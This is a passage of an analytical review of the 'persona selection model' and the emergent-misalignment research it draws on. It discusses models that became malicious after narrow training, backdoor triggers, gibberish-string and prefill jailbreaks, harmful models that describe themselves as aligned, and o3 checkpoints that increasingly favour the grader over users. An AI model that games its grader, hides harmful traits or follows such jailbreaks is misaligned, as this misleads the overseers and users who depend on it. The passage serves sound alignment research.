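*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of a paper that sets out the character hypothesis before reporting its experiments. It lists three expectations: that misalignment should be stronger when the training data expresses a character than when it merely contains errors, that a trigger should be able to switch on a learned character, and that prompts that suit the character should make jailbreaks more effective.

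They took existing questions about health, careers and cars and had a model write evil, sycophantic or fabricated answers. Two open models trained on the evil answers became far more misaligned than models trained on incorrect advice. They also kept their scores on a test of general knowledge, while training on incorrect advice lowered scores. The results also matched the expectations about triggers and jailbreaks.

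These tests were not very demanding. Almost any theory implies that training on evil answers will produce more evil than training on mistakes, and Betley and colleagues had already hidden misalignment behind a trigger a year earlier. The comparison also depends on an unusual baseline. Incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment in these models, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a great deal in GPT-4o with data from the same source. A sharper test would have used data whose implied character and surface content lead to different predictions, as the teaching control did.

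### Dearnaley's scorecard

Dearnaley's review covers eight papers in two parts and scores each as evidence for janus's account of simulators, extended to assistants. Dearnaley gives the Paris experiment almost no weight, since nearly any view of language models would predict its result, and finds little new support in Anthropic's study. Dearnaley gives the most praise to the paper by Wang and colleagues, saying it confirmed every prediction made from the theory.

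Those predictions appear in the first part of the same review, months after the results. Dearnaley argues that only malice, or something like it, explains code that always contains a security hole, whereas incompetence or sarcasm could also explain bad advice. Models trained on bad advice should therefore be wrong as well as malicious more often than models trained on the code. Someone could reach this conclusion without knowing the results, so it deserves some credit on Worrall's test. It fits one measure, since the advice models made factual errors in 61% to 92% of cases and the code model in 12%. But a model trained on false statements will tend to make more of them, whatever its character.

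Another measure fits worse than Dearnaley says. The review describes invented facts as quite rare in the code model, but Wang and colleagues report a rate of 68%, compared with 98% to 100% for the advice models and zero for the original GPT-4o.

Dearnaley also treats one passage of o3-mini's reasoning, about a "bad boy persona", as at least ten bits of evidence, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. That figure compares the theory with random chance rather than with its best rival. Such a remark would be less improbable under Johnson's account. If its probability were one in ten under Johnson's account and one in two under the character account, the passage would provide a little over two bits of evidence.

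Dearnaley is more careful about the bird names and the Hitler persona, and concedes that it is hard to tell how surprising other people found these results. The post asks readers to say how surprised they were. The review treats none of the eight papers as evidence against the theory, but it does not cover the experiment on unpopular tastes.

Dearnaley proposes a method that could produce forecasts. Someone who wants to predict the effect of training on a dataset can describe the dataset to a language model and ask what kinds of people would write such things. Given a description of the insecure code, Claude listed motives from teaching to sabotage and later listed which of them would spread to other behaviour. By then the answer was public, and Claude recognised emergent misalignment as soon as Dearnaley named it. It would be a fair test to ask the same question about a new dataset and publish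 the question and answer before training a model on it.

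## February 2026 onwards: the view is written down, challenged and tested

In June 2025 OpenAI reduced the character account to a single question about what sort of person would do well at a training task. In February 2026 Marks and colleagues expanded it into a theory they named the persona selection model, with four formal claims, a list of what it does not claim, and answers to apparent counterexamples. The essay came out a year after the insecure-code experiment, and one LessWrong reader objected that the theory would have explained the opposite results just as well.

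### The theory and its rule

In the formal version, Marks and colleagues claim that:

1. Pre-training teaches a language model a probability distribution over personas. This includes guesses about what the assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training updates this distribution, with each training example as evidence. Characters who would have given the reply in the example become more probable, and the others become less so.
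3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the context affect which version of the assistant replies.
4. The assistant's traits are a key influence on how the AI system behaves. To predict its behaviour, one should ask what the assistant would do.

In symbols, after training on replies *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on to inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the probability of a character *c* is proportional to

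P(*c*) · P(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *c*) · P(*y*₂ | *x*₂, *c*) · …

P(*c*) is the character's probability after pre-training. Each later term is the chance that this character would have given that reply to that input.

It follows from the second claim that training on an example should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. This rule for predicting generalisation also covers inoculation, because it takes the request into account as well as the answer. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying, who learns to be a bully, with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act.

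To apply the rule, someone has to describe the character, and people can describe the same character in different ways. In one of the essay's own examples, the team that ran the bird-name experiment trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it behaved like the evil Terminator of that film. Someone who had described the character in the training data as a loyal protector would have predicted kindness in any year. The rule gives the right answer only if the character is described as "the Terminator", and the theory includes no method for choosing the description.

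Only the third claim bears on whether the assistant's character is shallow, and it does not specify how wide the distribution over personas is. An assistant that breaks character in only one conversation in a million still has such a distribution.

Marks and colleagues also list five things they do not claim: that the assistant's character explains everything an AI system does, that post-training teaches no new skills, that the assistant is one consistent person, that the model always stays in character, and that it portrays the assistant perfectly. Post-training does teach some new skills, because no character in the training text knew how to operate Anthropic's software tools. These qualifications are sensible, but each removes a class of possible counterexamples. An assistant that is kind in one conversation and cruel in the next does not count against the theory. When Claude Opus 4.5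 answers a message consisting only of a programmer's placeholder with many lines of Python, that does not count against it either, although no helpful person would reply like that.

### Odd errors, self-contradiction and nonsense strings

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any person or fictional character would be evidence against their theory, though they admit such cases are often hard to judge. They discuss three kinds of behaviour that look unlike a person's, and suggest that in each case the network is still portraying the assistant, but badly.

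Assistants that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare this with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the digits to send coded messages. The author has stopped portraying the character only in the last case. Marks and colleagues think the network miscounts because it lacks the correct answer, like an author who doesn't know the right temperature.

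This explanation can be tested, though they do not mention this. If the network lacks the relevant knowledge, it should make the same mistake when no assistant is speaking, for example when it continues a page from a textbook. If it gets the answer right in the textbook but wrong as the assistant, missing knowledge cannot be the cause. A supporter could still say that the network models the assistant as someone who makes such mistakes, so the test is useful only if supporters rule out that reply beforehand.

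The example of self-contradiction comes from Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, told the user the sum was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised. The essay's best guess is that the network holds two incompatible beliefs about the assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. This conflict might produce strange behaviour, as contradictory stage directions might for an actor.

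This explanation adds little, because researchers had already observed the bias towards "no" and it redescribes that bias as a belief about a character. It implies that the problem should disappear if the user asks what 3 + 5 is, but a bias with no character behind it implies the same. The suggestion about trick questions is more specific. If it is right, telling the model that the question is not a trick should make it say "no" less often. But Marks and colleagues offer the suggestion only with a "perhaps", so a failed prediction would not count against the theory.

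The nonsense strings are the most serious case. Researchers have used automatic search to find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that the network represents the assistant as more willing to help someone who types such a string. They suggest that the string exploits a bug in the network and corrupts its portrayal of the assistant, much as getting a story's author drunk can change how a character behaves.

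Part of this explanation can be tested. The search selects strings that make the reply open with words such as "Sure, here's". The persona selection model implies that after such an opening, the network will infer that the assistant is complying and carry on. Replacing the opening with a refusal should then defeat the attack, even if the string is still there. But any account in which models continue text the way it began implies the same, and users were already jailbreaking models by writing the first words of the reply themselves. The other part of the explanation, that the string exploits a bug, has no stated limits, so any meaningless input that changes the assistant's behaviour could count as exploiting one.

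This treatment also creates a problem for T2, the amended optimistic position that an assistant's failures are shifts to other characters. According to the essay, a model attacked with a nonsense string is still playing the assistant, but badly. A defender of T2 who accepts the persona selection model must therefore accept that some failures are not shifts of character.

Because so many characters are available, it is even harder to find behaviour that fits none of them. A reader pointed out that personas need not resemble humans, since science fiction contains AIs that want only to make paperclips. Another reader added the Tooth Fairy and automated weather stations. This range of characters also underlies one of the essay's better pieces of evidence. The researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence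 by saying that the goal was making paperclips. It is hard to see how Anthropic's training could have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are common in writing about dangerous AI. That supports the claim that the assistant borrows from characters in text, although an account based on associations between words would also predict paperclips.

### How complete the theory is

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the assistant as a mask. At the other, it is an "operating system", which has no goals and runs the assistant much as a computer runs a program. Between them is the "router", a simple mechanism that selects which character to play. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, for example,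 it might learn to change character whenever the user seemed bored. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it.

Marks and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to choose between these with an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote a message in which a user offers the model either a problem about dice, which it likes, or a script for poisoning a city's water, which it dislikes, depending on a coin toss. They ended the message just before the result and had the model complete the user's sentence. When heads meant the dice problem, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each outcome about an even chance.

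In the experiment, the model was writing the user's words, so the assistant should not have been speaking. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired preferences, while supporters of the operating system view can say that the assistant's traits have carried over into other text. Marks and colleagues mention both explanations and conclude that such observations give little evidence either way. Nobody in the discussion was defending the extreme view that a trained model only predicts text, but the experiment does count against it.

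A reader suggested a more decisive test, based on another of the essay's examples, in which developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows and lies, or switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. The reader proposed training a detector on the first kind of deception and checking whether it also flags the second. If it doesn't, researchers could use the detector to find out whether a given deception comes from a character or from whatever chooses the characters.

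*role playing vs self modelling* questions an assumption that often accompanies the theory, namely that the assistant is on a par with every other character a network can play. Jack Lindsey, one of the essay's three authors, had pointed to an apparent symmetry between the assistant and a simulated John F. Kennedy. *role playing vs self modelling* replies that the real Kennedy could call his wife or sign a cheque, while a simulated Kennedy who tries will quickly find that he can't. An assistant that believes it is an AI system does not run into this problem. If this difference matters to a model, the assistant should become harder to dislodge as models act more in the world and see the results. That would count against the claim that the assistant's character is easily changed, but it would help anyone who wants that character to remain stable.

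### Would the theory have fitted the opposite result?

A commenter on LessWrong objected that, for most of the essay's evidence, someone could have told an equally plausible story if the results had come out the other way. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, a supporter could have claimed that the theory predicted a friendly assistant that codes badly, because secure code is hard to write and most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but poorly trained. The commenter concluded that surprising predictions made in advance would be much more valuable than explanations of known results.

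Marks replied that the training examples did not look like honest mistakes, because the assistant added security holes for no apparent reason. He found it implausible that people who do this are more often well-meaning than malicious, edgy or sarcastic. He also cited the bird names, arguing that outdated names surely go with living in the nineteenth century more than with living in the twenty-first. He therefore could not see how anyone would have presented a model that stayed in the present as a success for the theory. He denied having looked for evidence to fit a conclusion, saying that he and many others had been sceptical about personas until emergent misalignment changed their minds.

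He conceded that he would not have treated the absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the theory. He said only that it would not have been evidence in favour. The result can still be strong evidence for the theory, even if its absence would have been only weak evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that broad misalignment had a 50% chance on the character account and a 5% chance on its rivals. The result then favours the character account by ten to one, while a null result would have favoured the rivals by only about two to one (0.95 to 0.5). This depends on the result being improbable on the rival accounts. On Johnson's account, in which training strengthens a general concept of badness, its probability would have been higher than 5%.

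The commenter was not persuaded, saying that untrained developers write code with holes like these every day and that public collections of code are full of old programs and personal projects that nobody meant to be secure. If poor engineers far outnumber competent saboteurs, nearly all insecure code is innocent, even if saboteurs are somewhat more likely to write it. On that reasoning, a model that stayed harmless 99% of the time would have confirmed the theory. In reply to the point about changed minds, the commenter argued that Marks might also have moved towards the theory if the experiment had failed. To rule out hindsight, he would have had to register beforehand which result would support the theory.

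The commenter largely conceded the point about the bird names. To explain a model that stayed in the present, a supporter would have to suppose that some modern subculture enjoys old bird names, and the commenter admitted that this was a stretch without an actual example.

Marks rechecked the data and estimated that about a sixth of the examples inserted, unasked, a command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. In another example, which he picked at random, the assistant was working on an app for medical consultations and loaded patients' insurance details with a tool whose documentation warns in a large red box against using it on untrusted data. The assistant had only a few lines to fill in, and those lines always contained a security hole. On the point about armies of poor engineers, he thought one should compare the retrained model with the original. Malice is rare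 in the training text for both, so what matters is whether retraining increases it. He added, in the last reply of the exchange, that malicious answers are still quite rare in the retrained models.

### The missing ratio

In that last reply, Marks said the two agreed that insecure code is more likely to have a malicious author than an innocent one. But the commenter had said that nearly all insecure code has innocent authors. Marks and the commenter actually agreed that a malicious author is more likely than an innocent one to write insecure code. The commenter's two claims can both be true, as some arithmetic shows.

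Suppose there are 99 innocent programmers for every malicious one, and a malicious programmer is twice as likely to write a given piece of insecure code. The prior odds of malice are then 1 to 99, and each example multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, 2. After one example the odds are 2 to 99, so the author is almost certainly innocent, as the commenter said. But the model is trained on many pieces of code by the same assistant. After seven examples the odds are 2⁷ to 99, or 128 to 99, and malice is more likely than not.

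| Likelihood ratio per example | Chance of malice after one example | Chance of malice after seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 56% |
| 10 | 9% | over 99.99% |

If the ratio is 1, seven examples don't change the forecast, and no larger number would. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on a ratio that nobody fixed beforehand.

The experiment used about 6,000 examples, so the forecast is extremely sensitive to small differences. If each example counted separately, a ratio of 1.001 would raise the odds of malice to about four to one, while a ratio of 0.999 would lower them to about 1 in 40,000. No one can judge from experience whether saboteurs are a tenth of a per cent more likely than careless programmers to write a given line of code.

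The examples are not really independent either, because a careless programmer who makes a mistake once will probably make it again. Later examples therefore provide less evidence than the first few. A supporter could have explained a null result by saying that the ratio soon falls to 1.

Marks was probably right about the direction of the effect. Most of these examples look more like sabotage than carelessness, and someone could have judged that without knowing what the model did afterwards. By Worrall's standard, this gives the theory some support. The commenter was right that the explanation was not a forecast, and that the theory as stated does not specify how large the effect should be or how much evidence of innocence in the data would cancel it. Researchers could fix this for a new dataset by asking programmers how often an honest colleague would write each example, and publishing the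 ratio before training a model.

Another reader proposed an experiment in which the researchers would set the odds themselves through the training data. They would write documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and perhaps others about Sam, who likes basketball, Dutch painting and the beach. They would then train a model to like the beach and ask it for its favourite sport. The reader wondered how many more documents about John it would take before the model reliably chose football.

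In its simplest form, the persona selection model makes a definite prediction here. Liking the beach fits both characters equally well, so the ratio is 1 and the odds between them should stay as the documents set them. If the number of documents determines those odds, and there are three about John for each one about Sam, a model that has settled on one of the two should choose football about 75% of the time. If it always chose football, or chose the two sports equally often, the simple version would be wrong.

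### Forecasts in the essay

Most of the essay explains known results, but it also contains forecasts. The clearest concerns an assistant that must keep its instructions secret. Developers could train it to say either that it doesn't know its instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both answers protect the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie will make the assistant more willing to lie in general, and they recommend the second answer.

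This forecast is dated and predicts the direction of an effect. If the model lied about its instructions but stayed as honest as before about everything else, that would count against the theory. Testing the forecast would do little to distinguish the character account from Johnson's, which also implies that training on one kind of falsehood strengthens others. The essay doesn't estimate the size of the effect or report a test.

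Another forecast is that dangerous behaviour in future systems will have recognisable human causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and that networks will represent it much as they represent the same behaviour in people. This forecast is bolder, because many writers on AI risk expect alien motives. It is also vague about when this will happen, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may become much less useful as training changes.

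The rule also implies that narrow training in ethical conduct should suggest a good character and improve behaviour elsewhere. This would be the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training in bad conduct suggests a bad character. The closest result in the essay comes from Tice and colleagues (2026), who varied how often the pre-training text described AI systems behaving well or badly and found that the assistant's behaviour after post-training shifted in the same direction.

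Marks and colleagues had recommended adding stories about admirable AIs, so this looks like a successful forecast. When a reader pointed out that the post did not mention the study, Marks added it and explained that the original draft predated it. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check an unpublished draft, and Anthropic had already trained models on such stories. The training was also not narrow, because the descriptions were about how AI systems behave, which is what the researchers measured. A proper test would reward one small kind of ethical conduct and look for changes in unrelated kinds. It would also need a model with room to improve, since an ordinary assistant already does well on most such tests.

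### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

If harmful training gives a model a malicious character, one might expect the model to describe itself as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each resulting model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked it 150 times which it resembled more. They also asked each model 350 other questions, ten times each, and counted how many questions drew a harmful answer at least once.

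| Training data | Questions that drew a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme-sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security data | 97% | 0% |
| Legal data | 92% | 0% |

The models in the last two rows were about as harmful as those in the first but always identified with the aligned AI. They also disowned their bad answers. The researchers showed models one of their own replies beside an alternative and asked which they would be more likely to write. The model trained on financial advice chose its own very harmful replies 99% of the time. The model trained on insecure code chose its own harmful replies 14% of the time and its own harmless ones 97% of the time. Results for a larger Llama model split similarly by type of training data.

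Nobody forecast this result from the persona selection model. Weckauff and colleagues note that the theory does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, so the result does not refute it. A supporter could add that a competent saboteur would claim to be trustworthy. But someone who gives bad medical advice while posing as a helpful assistant is also hiding something, and the models trained on that advice readily called themselves misaligned. The supporter would have to explain, with the results already known, why one kind of deceiver admits it and the other does not.

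Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the code, security and legal data strengthened harmful traits but had little effect on the traits that govern self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model, as expected if the network controlled the two separately. This counts against the strong form of the character account, which holds that bad traits appear together in models because they do in people. The separation was incomplete, though. The three models that called themselves aligned still rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

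To tell whether such a model is lying or sincere, researchers would have to identify what it represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares role-play with emergent misalignment using probes, simple classifiers that separate true statements from false ones by their activations. At one layer of a Llama model, harmful training had turned the direction that separates true from false statements by about 55 degrees (a cosine of 0.58), so the researchers trained a new probe for each model. A lie detector built for the original assistant may therefore work poorly on the retrained one. That weakens one reason Marks and colleagues give for optimism about auditing, that networks reuse the representations they learned in pre-training.

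### Does harmful training damage every character?

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a network's ability to portray characters. They offer this to supplement persona selection. The two ideas lead to different predictions about roles other than the assistant. If training only makes the assistant more malicious, a model told to play a nurse or a farmer should do so as well as before. If training also damages the ability to portray characters, the model should play every role more crudely and less consistently.

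Models from four families played 100 characters and filled in a questionnaire about moral values, rating 30 items from 0 to 5. Each character answered each item ten times. After training on insecure code, the models gave extreme ratings far more often. For GPT-4o, answers of 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%. Characters also answered less consistently when a question was repeated.

A model that had become less capable might also fill in questionnaires badly, so Costa and Vicente ran two controls. None of the four families did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge. They also gave GPT-4o a shuffled table that matched letters to numbers and asked for the number beside a letter. All 300 answers were correct, so the extreme ratings did not come from a general failure to follow the questionnaire's instructions.

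The comparison with harmless training is less favourable to them. Models trained on secure code also became more erratic. Their consistency score fell by 60%, compared with 75% for models trained on insecure code, so most of the instability came with retraining of any kind. Training on secure code alone raised GPT-4o's extreme ratings to 48%. The result was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where GPT-4o's extreme ratings rose from 30% to 60% after insecure code but fell slightly, to 27%, after secure code.

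Evidence from the models' internal activations is mixed. Costa and Vicente recorded activations in versions of one large Qwen model as it prepared to play 1,000 characters. After harmful training, the activations varied along fewer effective dimensions than in the original model or the one trained on secure code, most clearly in the final layers. But they had only one training run for each condition. Researchers who compared smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models before and after narrow training found that the number of effective dimensions increased in every retrained model, including the harmless controls. They averaged activations over whole replies, whereas Costa and Vicente read them at the end of the prompt, which may explain the difference.

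The persona selection model did not predict the crude answers, but its supporters can accommodate them because they never claimed that a network portrays characters perfectly. Costa and Vicente took more of a risk by deriving a consequence for roles unrelated to insecure code. However, they published the hypothesis and the results together, so readers cannot tell from the dates whether the hypothesis came first.

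They also describe a finding by Li and colleagues that is hard to explain if a model switches to a general evil character. Before harmful training, Li's team measured how far various questions were from the training examples, and this distance predicted how harmful the answers would be after the training. Models that had only been told to be evil showed a different relationship between distance and harm, so harmful training and instructions to be evil do not seem to produce the same character.

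### Models that learn to please the grader

The models in all these experiments learned from examples of text, but developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on long tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) examines how such training affects a model's priorities. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader favoured.

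Marks and colleagues had discussed a possibility of this kind in February without forecasting it. They wrote that a large increase in post-training would give networks more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no persona. They had not seen their theory become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They thought it plausible both that the theory would stay as useful as before and that it would become much less useful, so no result about reward-seeking could contradict them.

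One can still try to apply their rule. Reinforcement learning strengthens replies that score well, and both a conscientious worker and someone who studies the examiner would give such replies. As long as the grader rewards only good work, both characters fit equally well and the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The ratio favours the second only on tasks where the reply that pleases the grader differs from the one that serves the user. The theory would therefore predict growing reward-seeking if the training contained enough of these badly graded tasks, but if reward-seeking didn't grow, the theory could explain that too, on the grounds that there were too few. As with insecure code, someone would have to estimate the ratio beforehand.

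On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which presents a mathematical framework that explains how traits spread during reinforcement learning without referring to characters. It implies that making training more varied with the same amount of computing power will favour strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one of these, because attention to what the grader rewards helps in every environment, whereas a debugging trick helps only with code.

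The growth of reward-seeking does not count as a new prediction of the framework, because the framework came after the o3 experiment. Its claim about variety is a forecast, which researchers can test by training models on different numbers of environments with the same computing power. The persona selection model does not imply this claim without further assumptions about which character would do well at everything.

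In the discussion of the February essay, a reader argued that heavy reinforcement learning would distort the assistant's character instead of replacing it. Marks asked whether this meant something descended from the assistant that no longer resembled any character in the training text, as the forelimbs of different mammals no longer resemble their common ancestor's. Another reader thought this might already have happened with GPT-4o, which formed unhealthy relationships with some users that may have had no precedent in the pre-training text. Marks also said that power-seeking and the gaming of evaluations could come either from a persona or from some other part of the network, and that one could hardly tell which from current evidence.

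*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true but argues that it will stop helping, because no kind superintelligence has existed and so no text describes how one thinks. A network trained to that level must therefore extrapolate. Reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics will shape the extrapolation, and people would not choose to grow wiser that way. A reader replied that the motives developers strengthen early will mostly persist, since the model never suddenly has to guess what a superintelligence would do. If later versions of o3 increasingly side with the grader, early motives do not simply persist, although that training run lacked the safety training that might have preserved them.

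The growth of reward-seeking cannot count against the persona selection model as published, because the published version leaves open how much the assistant's character explains. A complete version of the theory would hold that every lasting disposition comes from a character in human text, and a reward-seeking model that resembled no such character would be evidence against it. A model that had become a recognisable flatterer or careerist should also have acquired that character's other habits, including ones that earned no reward. If it had acquired only the tendency to side with the grader, the character account would add little to the explanation.

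The result counts more against T2's claim that an assistant's failures are reversible. A disposition that builds up in the weights over a long training run will survive a new conversation. Researchers could train the late versions of o3 for a few dozen more steps to see whether this removes the disposition, as it removed the effects of insecure code.
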